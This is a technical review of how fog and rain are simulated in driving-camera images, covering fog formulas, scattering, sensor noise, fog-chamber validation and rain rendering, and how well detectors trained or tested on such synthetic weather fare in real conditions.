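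Computer-generated scenes avoid the problem because the software that draws them has the distance to every point. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, added fog to 25,000 such scenes. Networks trained on them did better on real foggy streets around Zurich than earlier approaches had, and better still when the earlier foggy photographs were added to the training data. However, the streets in the generated scenes are artificial.

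### Choosing the airlight and the density

Errors in A matter most at long distances, where a pixel consists almost entirely of airlight. They can also determine whether an object is visible. In our 100-metre fog, a grey car with the value 0.6, seen at 50 metres against the horizon, differs from the horizon by 15 steps out of 255 if A is 0.86 but by only 2 if A is 0.64. Both values of A are plausible for daytime fog.

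Most programs estimate A from the clear photograph with the dark channel method. Most pixels in a clear photograph are dark in at least one of the three colours, while fog and sky are bright in all three. The method finds pixels whose darkest colour is still bright and takes A from them. In a clear photograph it can pick a white building instead of the sky, and some street photographs show no sky.

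Most Cityscapes photographs show sunny days. Whatever the value of A, the formula keeps their hard shadows, which real fog would soften. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected photographs with an overcast sky in which the program had taken A from a pixel labelled as sky. Of 3,475 carefully labelled photographs, 550 met both conditions. The researchers also added fog to 20,000 roughly labelled photographs without this selection, accepting worse pictures to get more variety.

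β, by contrast, follows directly from the visibility that a tester wants. The three usual densities of Foggy Cityscapes have β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and Sakaridis and colleagues also made two denser versions with 0.03 and 0.06, or visibilities of about 100 and 50 metres. To find out how dense a real fog is, Ding and colleagues tracked landmarks while a car drove toward them. The same landmark gains contrast as the car approaches, and the shape of that curve gives β. They recorded 52 drives in fog near Edinburgh, and for 51 of them they drove the same route again two weeks later under a clear, overcast sky.

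To make fog patchy, programmers vary β with a noise pattern like those used for the ImageNet-C clouds. *UniSER* (2025), which describes a network for removing haze and similar effects from pictures, made part of its training data by adding such textures to depth-based haze. If the pattern is drawn on the image, it has the same faults as a cloud overlay. Defining it in three-dimensional space and adding up β along each line of sight keeps the pattern in place while the car drives through it. Mohamed and Huang mention one such method, FoHIS, which also varies the fog with height.

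Because distance determines the amount of fog, the formula also gives matching fog to both images of a stereo pair and to successive frames. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) applies it to computer-generated stereo videos to test software that estimates motion and distance. It scores a program by how much its output changes between the clean and foggy frames, so, like the metamorphic tests of steering software, it needs no correct answer. But it sets the strength of the fog by a general measure of image similarity, so the results still don't show at what visibility a program begins to fail.

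### One coefficient or three

Researchers disagree over whether red, green and blue light need separate values of β. Von Bernuth's group argues that real fog affects each wavelength differently. They calculated a coefficient for each colour with Mie theory, which describes how a sphere's size and the light's wavelength affect scattering. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, did a similar calculation for a population of droplets of different sizes. Mohamed and Huang use one coefficient, arguing that fog droplets scatter all visible colours about equally, which is why fog looks white or grey.

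Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin (2019), in *Light Transmission in Fog*, measured how extinction varies with wavelength by shining a halogen lamp through artificial fog in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber and recording how much light arrived at each wavelength. Extinction varied by a factor of up to about 1.3 over the visible range, where the WMO treats it as constant. If two colour channels differed by that much, a fog that let through 22 percent of one colour over 50 metres would let through 14 percent of the other. The real difference is probably smaller, because a camera's channels are closer together than the ends of the measured range.

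Droplet size may explain much of the disagreement. In Mie theory, extinction hardly depends on the colour of light once a droplet is much larger than the wavelength. The chamber fogs contained many droplets with a radius of about half a micrometre, close to the wavelength of green light, while sea fog consists mostly of droplets with a radius of 5 to 10 micrometres. Extinction may therefore depend more on colour in the chamber than in coastal fog. Duthon and colleagues want the chamber's fogs compared with natural ones.

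Mohamed and Huang support their choice with more than 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog, in which the average airlight was almost equally bright in red, green and blue. This is good evidence for a grey A but weaker evidence for a single β, because even if β differed between colours, very deep fog would still look grey under grey light, and cameras adjust their colours to make such scenes neutral.

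Fog colour probably affects a detector less than density and distance do. Venkatachalam and colleagues applied their three-colour fog to KITTI photographs and ran a standard pedestrian detector on them. Its AP was 0.43 in clear weather, 0.41 at a visibility of 75 metres, 0.39 at 50 and 0.37 at 30. The decline is surprisingly mild, since a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps only 14 percent of the contrast in the densest fog. Many of the labelled pedestrians may have been close to the car, and a computed image without sensor noise preserves faint differences that a real camera might lose. Von Bernuth and colleagues, also using KITTI, saw another detector's AP fall from 70.5 to 3.7 percent as they increased fog and falling snow together, with fog causing most of the drop. The effect of physics-based fog on KITTI evidently ranges from a slight decline in detection to an almost complete loss, depending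 on the settings and the detector.

### Early gains on real fog

If computed fog resembles real fog in the features a network uses, training on computed fog should improve performance in real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues tested this with Foggy Driving, a set of 101 photographs of real fog, half taken with a phone around Zurich and half found on the web. A network that assigns a class to every pixel scored an mIoU of 34.9 percent on these photographs after training on clear Cityscapes images, and 37.8 percent after further training on 498 carefully selected images with computed fog.

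The quality of the depth map contributed to this gain. Filling the holes by copying the nearest known distance, without smoothing, gave a score of 36.2, which removed more than half of the improvement. Fog density also affected the score. Training with β = 0.005 or 0.01 gave nearly the same result, while β = 0.02 gave 36.1, perhaps because most of the real photographs showed light or medium fog. For a detector, training in the lightest fog raised the AP for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 percent but left the AP for people at 10.3. The detector test used only 33 photographs, so a few cars more or less could change the result.

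### Clear2Fog: realistic to people, little different to a detector

In May 2026 Mohamed and Huang published Clear2Fog, a program that adds fog to almost any clear photograph and, with the same visibility setting, to lidar data. It combines the distances from Depth Pro with a new way of choosing the airlight, A. The program applies the dark channel method only to pixels more than 1,000 metres away, so that it doesn't take the airlight from a nearby building. It then discards the colour, which would otherwise turn the fog blue under a blue sky, and limits the brightness to between 0.637 and 0.856. These limits are the average airlight brightness in two datasets of real fog, Seeing Through Fog and ACDC. Because they are averages, many real fogs must be darker or brighter than Clear2Fog allows.

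Mohamed and Huang compared Clear2Fog with Multifog KITTI (Mai and colleagues, 2021), which applies the same fog formula to 7,481 KITTI photographs, using distances from lidar completion and visibilities from 20 to 80 metres. They showed 22 people 20 street scenes, each in both versions with equal visibility, next to the clear original, and asked which fog looked more realistic. People chose Clear2Fog in 92.95 percent of the 440 comparisons. The preference is clear, but the study used only 20 scenes and one competitor. The participants saw no photographs of real fog, so the study does not show how closely Clear2Fog resembles it.

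Mohamed and Huang next tested whether the better-looking fog improves a detector's performance. They trained detectors on foggy KITTI images from each program, trained them further on real fog from Seeing Through Fog, and tested them on other real images from that collection. Averaged over three training runs, the scores were 0.259 mAP for Clear2Fog at one density, 0.272 for Clear2Fog at mixed densities and 0.279 for Multifog KITTI, whose fog people had rejected. The runs varied by about 0.01, so the differences are not statistically significant.

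But the detectors trained on slightly different pictures from the ones people had judged. For this experiment, Mohamed and Huang gave both programs the distances from Depth Pro to isolate the effect of the airlight. This removed the clear patches of sky in Multifog KITTI that may have put people off. The experiment does show that a tinted or overly bright airlight hardly matters for training a detector, at least when the detector then trains on real fog. That is plausible, since a detector relies more on shapes and edges than on the overall colour of a scene.

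Without any training on real fog, the result was worse. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on clear images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of American driving recordings, and others on foggy versions of the same images. The fog had either a fixed visibility of 150 metres or a mixture from 50 to 300 metres. They tested all of them on further Waymo images and on their 1,140 images of real fog:

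| Training images | mAP, clear Waymo | mAP, computed fog (150 m) | mAP, real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog, fixed density | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog, mixed densities | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on computed fog considerably improved detection in computed fog. The advantage disappeared in real fog, where the detector that had never seen fog did marginally best, so testing only on computed fog would have been misleading. Training on Multifog KITTI also gave no advantage in the same kind of test, where detectors trained on its foggy images and on the clear originals both scored 0.060.

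The low scores don't establish how realistic computed fog is, because they may also reflect differences in camera, country and labelling. A detector trained only on the real-fog training images from Seeing Through Fog reached 0.255, but its higher score could be due to the real fog or to training on the same camera, European roads and labelling habits as in the test. The 0.255 also comes from a test portion of about 15 percent of the images, while the low scores come from all 1,140. The detector trained on clear images fell from 0.335 to 0.264 when fog was the only change, and to 0.065 when the camera, the country and the labels changed too. If most of this second drop has nothing to do with fog, even perfect fog in the training images could have improved the low scores only slightly. Running the same detectors on clear-weather images from the Seeing Through Fog camera would separate the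 effect of fog from that of the other changes.

Mohamed and Huang then trained the detectors first on the synthetic images and then on the real ones. With the usual learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the network, the detectors scored between 0.236 and 0.249, below the 0.255 from real images alone. With a rate ten times higher, they scored 0.257 and 0.261 after Clear2Fog, and 0.267 after Multifog KITTI, the older program. That last score is the largest gain, at 0.0117, but the gain may be overstated because Mohamed and Huang compared the rates on the test images and quote the real-only score at the usual rate.

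All these experiments concern training, but a tester needs to know whether a detector that loses a pedestrian at 50 metres in computed fog also loses that pedestrian in real fog of the same visibility. A tester can't learn this from the preference of 22 people or an mAP from another continent. The paired drives near Edinburgh come closer to providing the evidence. An engineer could estimate β from a foggy drive, add fog with that β to the clear recording of the same road, and compare the distances at which a detector first finds the parked cars and signs that appear in both.

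## Headlights, repeated scattering and the camera's own processing

Even with perfect distances, the depth formula leaves out repeated scattering and light from lamps. It also models light only as far as the lens, whereas a detector receives an image that the camera has exposed, digitised and processed.

### Lamps in the fog

Suppose the pedestrian 50 metres ahead is crossing the road at night beside an oncoming car. The ambient light A is close to zero, so the formula darkens the whole picture, including the headlights, and adds almost no light around them. In real fog, the headlights light up the droplets around them, creating a halo that can cover the pedestrian.

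Bijelic and colleagues recorded such halos in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber. In fog with a visibility of 50 to 60 metres, an oncoming car with its high beams on hid objects in front of and near it. The contrast between the three test boards vanished quickly beyond 15 metres, where they entered the glare. Even without the oncoming car, the depth formula needed adjusting, because the test car's own headlights did not light all the air in front of the camera. The researchers gave the airlight a separate extinction coefficient and shifted the starting distance, and the formula then fitted well.

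By day, surfaces in the scene also reflect light into the fog, and a white wall reflects much more than dark asphalt. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) criticises the depth formula for leaving out this indirect light as well as for its treatment of lamps.

### Where droplets send the light

To calculate a halo, a program needs the *phase function*, which describes how much of the scattered light goes in each direction. Many programs use a formula that the astronomers Louis Henyey and Jesse Greenstein published in 1941:

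p(θ) = (1/4π) × (1 − g²) / (1 + g² − 2g cos θ)^(3/2)

Here θ is the angle by which a droplet deflects the light, and g is the average of cos θ. If g is 0, the light spreads evenly in all directions. If g is close to 1, most of it continues almost straight ahead. Xie and colleagues chose 0.87 empirically, and *AutoWeather4D* uses 0.8. The table compares both with even scattering, which would give 1 at every angle:

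| Deflection | g = 0.87 | g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 111 | 45 |
| 10° | 27 | 22 |
| 30° | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 90° | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 180° | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With g = 0.87, half of the scattered light turns by less than 13 degrees, and only about 3 percent turns by more than 90 degrees.

Geiger, Liemert and colleagues (2023), in *Single scattering models for radiative transfer of isotropic and cone-shaped light sources*, calculated the halo of a lamp from light that meets exactly one droplet. For a lamp of power 1 that shines equally in all directions, the brightness along one line of sight is

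L = (β/4π) ∫ p(θ) × exp(−β(l + R)) / R² dl

The integral adds up the contributions of all points on the line. A point at distance l from the camera lies at distance R from the lamp. The lamp's light falls off as 1/R² as it spreads out, the droplets at the point scatter part of it toward the camera, and the fog removes some of it both on its way to the point and on its way to the camera.

Geiger and colleagues added such halos to a photograph of traffic lights about 35 metres away, in fog with an extinction coefficient β of 0.0287 per metre. They calculate visibility as 4/β, which gives 139 metres, whereas the 5 percent convention gives 104 metres. An earlier method blurred every lamp by 12 pixels, regardless of the distance or the fog. The new halos depend on both, and also on droplet size. At equal visibility, two fog types with different droplet sizes produced very different halos. Visibility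 alone therefore doesn't determine how a traffic light looks in fog, although it may be enough to determine the contrast of a daytime scene.

Light can also meet several droplets, and how often it does depends on the *optical thickness*, which is β times the distance. For the pedestrian at 50 metres in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the optical thickness is 1, so 37 percent of the light meets no droplet, another 37 percent meets one and 26 percent meets more than one. At a distance equal to the visibility, 80 percent meets more than one. Because most deflections are small, much of the light that meets more than one droplet still reaches the camera and blurs the picture.

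Repeated scattering spreads light over wider angles, so it matters less in the bright core of a halo. Geiger and colleagues found that their single-scattering formula was within 10 percent of a full simulation at an optical thickness of 2. They checked it against simulations, not photographs of real lamps in fog.

### Following light through the fog

*Volumetric path tracing* includes repeated scattering by simulating random light paths, usually backwards from the camera:

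1. The program sends a ray from a pixel into the scene.
2. It draws a random distance to the next droplet. The average is 1/β, or 50 metres in fog with a visibility of 150 metres.
3. If a surface is closer than that, the ray bounces off it as the material dictates. Otherwise the droplet deflects the ray in a random direction drawn from the phase function.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until the path reaches a lamp or the sky, and notes how much light the path carries.
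5. It averages many such paths for each pixel.

The average is grainy at first, and halving the grain takes four times as many paths. Cerema, the French institute that runs the Clermont-Ferrand chamber, wrote SWEET, a path tracer for automotive cameras. *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator* (2024) compares it with Mitsuba, an established research program. In strongly scattering fog, computing one brightness value on a laptop graphics card took up to 0.9 seconds with SWEET and 2.25 seconds with Mitsuba. At 0.9 seconds per pixel, a million-pixel image would take about ten days, although renderers usually use far fewer paths per pixel.

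Very dense fog is even harder to simulate. Cerema wants SWEET to handle optical thicknesses up to 20, equivalent to viewing an object 67 metres away in fog with a visibility of 10 metres. For a small lamp, the two programs already differed by more than 20 percent at thicknesses above 10.

Driving simulators that must produce pictures in real time, such as CARLA, use simpler attenuation laws. Mohamed and Huang also kept the depth formula for Clear2Fog, partly because a more complete method needs much more memory and time.

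### From scene to picture in SynFog

SynFog is the fullest published example of a fog simulation that continues through the camera. Xie and colleagues generated 500 street scenes by computer and rendered each under sky light alone and with street lamps and vehicle lights added. Each version comes in clear air and at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. The whole chain is

picture = processing(sensor(optics(L)) + n)

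L is the light from the scene, which path tracing supplies, and n is the sensor noise. The optics step slightly blurs the picture and darkens its edges, so that a point 30 degrees off the camera's axis keeps 56 percent of its light. The sensor step turns light into electric charge, amplifies it and converts it to numbers, using measured properties of a Mi 10 Pro phone. The processing step corrects the black level and white balance, fills in the colours that each cell did not record, and applies colour and gamma correction. Xie and colleagues do not list automatic exposure or compression among the steps, and a car camera may process its pictures differently from this phone.

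To check the simulation, they built a glass fog chamber 1.5 metres long, 0.5 metres wide and 0.5 metres high. They lined it with black cloth, lit it from the front with light bars and filled it with mist from an ultrasonic atomiser. Two fans spread the mist evenly. A laser beam crossed the mist to a power meter, which gave the extinction coefficient:

β = ln(P₀/P) / u

P₀ is the laser power in clear air, P is the power in fog, and u is the length of the beam's path. If the fog halves the power over one metre, β is 0.69 per metre and the visibility is 4.3 metres.

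Xie and colleagues hid a colour chart in mist inside a dark chamber with lamps at the front, then photographed the chart every second as the mist cleared. They simulated each photograph by path tracing in a virtual copy of the chamber. Across the chart's 24 colour patches, the simulation followed the real trend as the fog thickened, but the depth formula did not. The result supports path tracing for fog lit by nearby lamps. It is weaker evidence about daylight, because this setup is about the hardest case for the depth formula.

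### What SynFog changed for a detector

The detection experiment was indirect. Xie and colleagues trained two defogging networks, which turn foggy pictures into clear ones, on different synthetic datasets. They used these networks to clean up photographs of real fog and ran a standard detector, YOLOv8, on the results. SynFog-β in the table contains the SynFog scenes with fog from the depth formula:

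| Defogging network | Training data | mAP, Foggy Zurich | mAP, Seeing Through Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECR-Net | Foggy Cityscapes | 69.7% | 54.8% |
| AECR-Net | SynFog without sensor noise | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| AECR-Net | SynFog | 71.5% | 55.5% |
| DehazeFormer | Foggy Cityscapes | 67.9% | 54.9% |
| DehazeFormer | SynFog-β | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| DehazeFormer | SynFog | 69.7% | 55.3% |

The comparison between SynFog and SynFog-β is the cleanest because they use the same scenes and distances. SynFog scores ten points higher on Foggy Zurich, but the two score the same on Seeing Through Fog. The depth formula alone can't explain the ten points, since Foggy Cityscapes uses the same formula and scored 67.9. The cause may be how the formula's airlight estimate interacts with computer-generated scenes.

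The AECR-Net rows are more informative. Without sensor noise, SynFog did no better than Foggy Cityscapes, despite its path-traced light. Adding the noise raised the scores by 2.0 and 0.8 points. These gains are small, and the datasets also differ in size and content (SynFog had 1,350 training pairs and Foggy Cityscapes 8,925). Still, in this experiment modelling the noise seems to have helped at least as much as modelling the light.

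### Why noise matters more in fog

Light arrives in separate photons, so the number that a camera cell catches varies randomly from one exposure to the next. This variation, called *shot noise*, is about the square root of the number caught. Fog reduces the difference in brightness between a pedestrian and the background, but the airlight keeps the total light high, so the shot noise doesn't shrink with the difference.

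Take the coat and wall from the earlier example, with brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.5, in fog with a visibility of 100 metres and an airlight of 0.8. Assume that grey levels are proportional to light and that a cell at level 255 has caught 10,000 photons. A program that stretches the contrast back to its clear-weather value also multiplies the noise:

| Grey levels | Clear | Fog, 50 m | Fog, 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
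| Difference between coat and wall | 77 | 17 | 4 |
| Noise on the wall | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Noise after stretching | 1.8 | 10 | 45 |

At 100 metres, the stretched picture has its original contrast again, but it is so grainy that a single pixel is little help in telling coat from wall. A detector can still combine many pixels, so it may find a large object even when it would miss a small one.

The depth formula multiplies the noise already in a clear photograph by the transmission, along with everything else. Noise of 1.8 levels on the wall falls to 0.09 levels at 100 metres, and stretching the contrast brings it back to 1.8, as if there had been no fog. Rounding to whole grey levels prevents this exact recovery, but the computed picture still lacks the grain of a real fog photograph. A detector that relies on faint contrast may therefore pass in computed fog and fail in real fog.

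In *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit Through Atmospheric Scattering Media*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the limit of imaging through fog by photographing a black-and-white test chart 16 metres away in a fog chamber in Shanghai. With a sensitive 16-bit camera, details disappeared when their contrast fell below about three times the noise. With an 8-bit camera, coarse brightness steps set the limit instead. In an outdoor test over 5 kilometres, averaging 200 frames reduced the noise enough to extend the range by a factor of 1.2. Recording the frames took 20 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 280 metres, so a moving vehicle can't use this method.

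### What a finished picture leaves out

An overlay on a finished 8-bit picture skips the noise and three other parts of the camera's work:

- **Exposure control.** Bright fog can make a camera shorten its exposure, which darkens a nearby pedestrian in a way that the overlay doesn't show. The finished picture has also lost the true brightness of lamps. A headlight 100 times brighter than the camera's white level still appears pure white after fog has removed 78 percent of its light. The depth formula starts from 255 and, with A near zero, turns the headlight into a dark grey 57. A detector that recognises cars at night by their lights could miss this one only because of the error.
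- **Tone curves.** Some cameras brighten shadows or stretch contrast in dull parts of the picture. In real fog, this can make a pedestrian easier to detect, or amplify noise into false objects. An overlay comes after this step, so it removes contrast that the camera might have restored.
- **Compression.** To save space, compression discards faint detail, possibly including the four grey levels between coat and wall. If the fog comes after compression, those four levels survive.

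Testing these effects one at a time misses how they combine. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests driving models that turn camera images into actions. It treats fog, random noise and brightness changes to 0.4 or 1.6 times the original as separate disturbances, so its foggy images never include the noise that a camera would add. Its fog strengths are also hard to interpret, because it equates a coefficient of 0.3 with a visibility of about 500 metres and 0.7 with about 100 metres, but a fivefold drop in visibility requires a fivefold rise in the coefficient.

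Adding the fog to raw sensor data, before the camera processes it, avoids part of the problem. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) applies the depth formula at this stage, when pixel values are still nearly proportional to light, and later steps then process the foggy signal. The formula still shrinks the noise in the clear recording, so a realistic simulation must add the missing shot noise afterwards. Real raw data are now available for comparison in *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2024), which presents 7,785 raw images with labelled objects from 62 classes, in conditions that include fog, rain and low light.

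### Cameras in fog chambers

The most direct check of the depth formula comes from Cerema. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, filmed 100 people walking through a model street in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber, both in clear air and in fog with a visibility of about 23 metres. They then added fog of the same visibility to the clear images with the depth formula and ran the detector YOLOv3 on all three sets. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is closely related to AP:

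| Pedestrians | Clear air | Chamber fog | Computed fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Without bulky accessories | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| With large accessories, such as a box or umbrella | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Segonne and Duthon describe the gap between chamber fog and computed fog as about 10 percent. The gap is larger when measured as a drop from the clear-air score. The detector's score fell by 0.09 points in chamber fog and by 0.15 in computed fog, or two-thirds more. The detector would therefore have found some pedestrians in the chamber that it missed in computed fog.

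Segonne and Duthon suspect that their airlight value, which they took from the brightest tenth of the pixels, contributes to the mismatch between real and computed fog. Forward-scattered light, which the formula treats as lost, could also contribute. So could an error of a metre or two in visibility, because the score in chamber fog rose from 0.50 at a visibility of 19 to 21 metres to 0.64 at 24 to 26 metres.

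According to *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, the fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand can produce visibilities from 10 to 1,000 metres but is only 30 metres long. Experimenters therefore use very dense fog to imitate longer distances. A pedestrian 18 metres away in 23-metre visibility loses as much contrast as one 50 metres away in 64-metre visibility, but appears almost three times as tall in the image and is easier to detect.

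Bijelic and colleagues found that contrast fell by similar amounts with the chamber's small and large droplets, so visibility alone may describe fog well enough to predict the contrast of nearby boards. But they did not compare the shapes of halos, where droplet size should matter most.

They also tested a gated camera, which sends out a laser pulse and opens its shutter only after a delay. With a delay of 90 nanoseconds, it excludes light returning from the first 13.5 metres, including the bright backscatter from nearby fog. The camera repeats this 2,000 times for each image and filters out colours other than the laser's. It kept clear contrast between the boards even with the oncoming high beams on. The depth formula can't simulate such a camera because it has no term for when light arrives.

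*From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) used 5,495 pairs of clear and foggy pictures of a flat screen, with the foggy ones taken through 114 millimetres of theatrical fog in a small chamber. Since all the light crosses the same thickness of fog, the depth formula predicts that fine and coarse patterns lose the same share of contrast. In the photographs, the share of contrast that fine patterns kept was about a third of the share that coarse ones kept, an 8.9-fold difference in power. Blur from scattering would produce such a difference, although uneven fog could also contribute by adding broad bright patches. The pairs can't show how fog's effect changes with distance, but they show a loss of fine detail that neither a uniform white overlay nor the depth formula reproduces.

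## Rain and snow in camera images

Fog changes a photograph through one process, whose strength depends on distance, while rain changes it in several ways at once. On the street with the pedestrian 50 metres ahead, drops close to the camera blur into streaks during the exposure. Drops farther away are too small to see individually, but together they weaken the light from the pedestrian and add airlight, much as fog does. Drops that land on the windshield or lens bend the light and may hide the pedestrian. Rain clouds darken the street, and the wet road reflects lamps and vehicles. Snow fills the air with flakes and covers lane markings and kerbs.

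A streak overlay such as DeepTest's rain filter adds streaks but none of rain's other effects. A detector that passes such a test has been shown to handle only thin bright lines, which may be the least harmful effect of rain.

### From millimetres per hour to streaks

*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) describes a program that adds a chosen amount of rain to a clear photograph. The program needs a depth map and a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour (1 mm/h is one litre of water per square metre each hour). The paper classes about 10 mm/h as moderate rain and more than 50 mm/h as heavy. Outside the tropics, rates above 200 mm/h usually last only a few minutes.

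The rate determines how many drops of each size the air contains. The program relies on measurements from Ottawa, which the meteorologists Marshall and Palmer summarised in 1948:

N(D) = 8,000 × exp(−4.1 R^(−0.21) D)

R is the rain rate in mm/h, D is the drop diameter in millimetres, and N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre per millimetre of diameter. By this formula, increasing the rain rate from 5 to 50 mm/h multiplies the number of drops larger than 1 millimetre by 5, and the number larger than 3 millimetres by almost 50. Heavy rain therefore has a larger share of large drops, so drawing more copies of the same streak doesn't turn light rain into heavy rain.

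A camera resolves very few of these drops. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 3-millimetre drop shrinks to a single pixel at a distance of 3 metres. For the KITTI camera, Halder and colleagues calculated that only 1.24 percent of the drops cover a pixel or more at 50 mm/h, and 0.7 percent at 5 mm/h. The program draws these drops as streaks and treats the rest as a veil with the transmission

t = exp(−0.312 R^0.67 d)

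The paper doesn't give a unit for the distance d, but it must be kilometres. If it were metres, rain of 5 mm/h would hide everything beyond about 3 metres. In kilometres, the formula gives these values:

| Rainfall rate | Visibility | Light left at 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h | 3,300 m | 96% | 91% |
| 50 mm/h | 700 m | 81% | 65% |
| 100 mm/h | 440 m | 71% | 51% |
| 200 mm/h | 280 m | 58% | 34% |

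Even rain at 50 mm/h reduces contrast less than the lightest fog in Foggy Cityscapes does, and a pedestrian 50 metres away still has four-fifths of their original contrast.

The length of a streak depends on the exposure time. A 3-millimetre drop falls at about 8 metres per second, so it covers 40 millimetres in an exposure of 5 milliseconds and 16 millimetres in one of 2 milliseconds. Two metres from the camera, those distances are 20 and 8 pixels. A car travelling at 50 km/h advances 69 millimetres in 5 milliseconds, farther than the drop falls, so the streaks fan out from the direction of travel. A filter that gives every streak the same slant is therefore realistic only when the car is parked. Halder and colleagues took the car's speed from satellite positioning where the dataset recorded it and otherwise drew it at random.

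The streak is also faint, because the drop covers any one point for only a small part of the exposure. The 3-millimetre drop falls its own diameter in about 0.4 milliseconds, so it supplies about 8 percent of the light at that point in a 5-millisecond exposure and 19 percent in a 2-millisecond one. A shorter exposure therefore makes streaks shorter but less faint.

A raindrop works like a fisheye lens that gathers light from a field 165 degrees wide. To get the drop's brightness, the program adds 94 percent of the average brightness of that field to 6 percent of the average brightness of the entire surroundings. If the sum is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a streak in front of a dark wall with the value 0.2 is 8 grey levels out of 255 brighter than the wall in the longer exposure and 19 levels brighter in the shorter one. In front of a sky with the value 0.8, the streak is slightly darker than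 the sky. Real streaks also show up mainly against dark surfaces, whereas opaque white lines stand out equally against every surface darker than they are.

Since a car camera sees only 70 to 100 degrees of the surroundings, the program estimates the rest from the picture. Halder and colleagues compared rain rendered from this estimate with rain rendered from panoramas that recorded the light from all directions. The two looked similar, though less so in asymmetrical scenes. Because drops wobble as they fall, the program picks streak shapes from a database of 20 streaks with 10 variants each. It also blurs streaks that are out of focus.

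Finally, the program restores the picture's original average brightness to mimic how a camera would adjust its exposure under dark clouds. It does not add wet surfaces or splashes, which would require data on the location and material of every surface.

### Wet streets without a rain gauge

In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) compared this physics-based rain with a learned version. They trained CycleGAN, an image translator similar to DeepRoad's, on clear and rainy photographs from nuScenes. They also combined the two methods by translating the image first and then adding the calculated veil and streaks.

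| Effect | Physics-based | Learned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks | From the rate in mm/h | Hardly any | From the rate in mm/h |
| Veil | From rate and distance | Not separately | From rate and distance |
| Drops on the lens | None | Blur over the whole picture | Blur over the whole picture |
| Dark sky and gloom | None | Yes | Yes |
| Wet, reflective road | None | Yes, sometimes wrong | Yes, sometimes wrong |

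The learned version once added a pole's reflection to the middle of a street that had no pole. Its images are blurred because the training photographs had drops on the lens, which the network couldn't separate from the scene. Users also can't set the amount of rain. In the combined version they can adjust only the falling rain, so the road looks equally wet at 5 and at 200 mm/h.

Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate the realism of 42 images on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographs of real rain averaged 0.77, rain generated by a learned model 0.68, physics-based rain 0.44, and a combination of the two methods 0.52. Three older sets of synthetic rain, whose density does not correspond to any rainfall rate, scored between 0.08 and 0.30. In a follow-up, 52 of the participants said what had guided their ratings. They cited both wetness and falling rain for the real photographs, but only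 wetness for the learned model's images.

Such ratings depend on which other images people see. In the 2019 study, where 35 people saw no rain generated by a learned model, the physics-based images scored 0.57 and real photographs 0.78. People evidently forgive a misplaced reflection more readily than a road that looks dry. The reflection could matter more for a detector, since it may look like an object.

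### Losses in rendered and in real rain

Both studies ran six detectors on 7,481 KITTI images with physics-based rain. At 200 mm/h, every detector lost at least 12 percent of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25 to 30 percent. The abstracts summarise this as a loss of about 15 percent. Six networks that assign a class to every pixel did much worse on 2,995 Cityscapes images. All six lost nearly 60 percent or more in strong rain, and one, ESPNet, lost 85 percent. Tremblay and colleagues also tested two networks that estimate distances from a single picture. Their abstract reports a sixfold increase in error, but the text gives a threefold increase for physics-based rain at 200 mm/h, so the larger figure may be for the combined version.

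Most of the loss in pixel classification must come from the streaks, faint as they are, rather than from the veil. Halder and colleagues also added fog to the same images, down to a visibility of 30 metres, and heavy fog reduced the networks' performance by as little as 30 percent. Rain of 200 mm/h reduced it by twice as much, even though visibility was about 280 metres. The streaks add edges that the networks were not trained on.

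Tremblay and colleagues then measured the effect of real rain. They sorted nuScenes images into clear and rainy ones, checked the labels against historical weather records and tested one network for each task:

| Task | Physics-based rain, 200 mm/h | Real rain in nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Score 12 to 30% lower | 24.7 to 11.1 mAP (55% lower) |
| Pixel classification | Score nearly 60% lower or worse | 40.8 to 18.7 AP (54% lower) |
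| Distance error | 3 times as large | 1.2 times as large |

For detection, the running text gives 32.5 and 16.3 mAP instead, but in either case the score fell by half or more.

These real images show no falling rain. They are dark, with an overcast sky and blurred drops on the lens. The physics-based version adds visible rain but leaves out these other effects. Pixel classification worsened by similar amounts on the real and rendered images, but probably for different reasons, so the similarity does not confirm the model. Extreme rendered rain also understated the loss in detection and greatly overstated the error in distances.

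The two sets of real images also show different streets, and the rainy test images come from only 15 drives. For pixel classification, the researchers labelled only 25 clear and 25 rainy images by hand and tested a network trained on Cityscapes. Nobody measured the rainfall rate. The performance losses on real images are a rough guide to how much harder rainy drives are, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from darkness, lens drops or unfamiliar streets.

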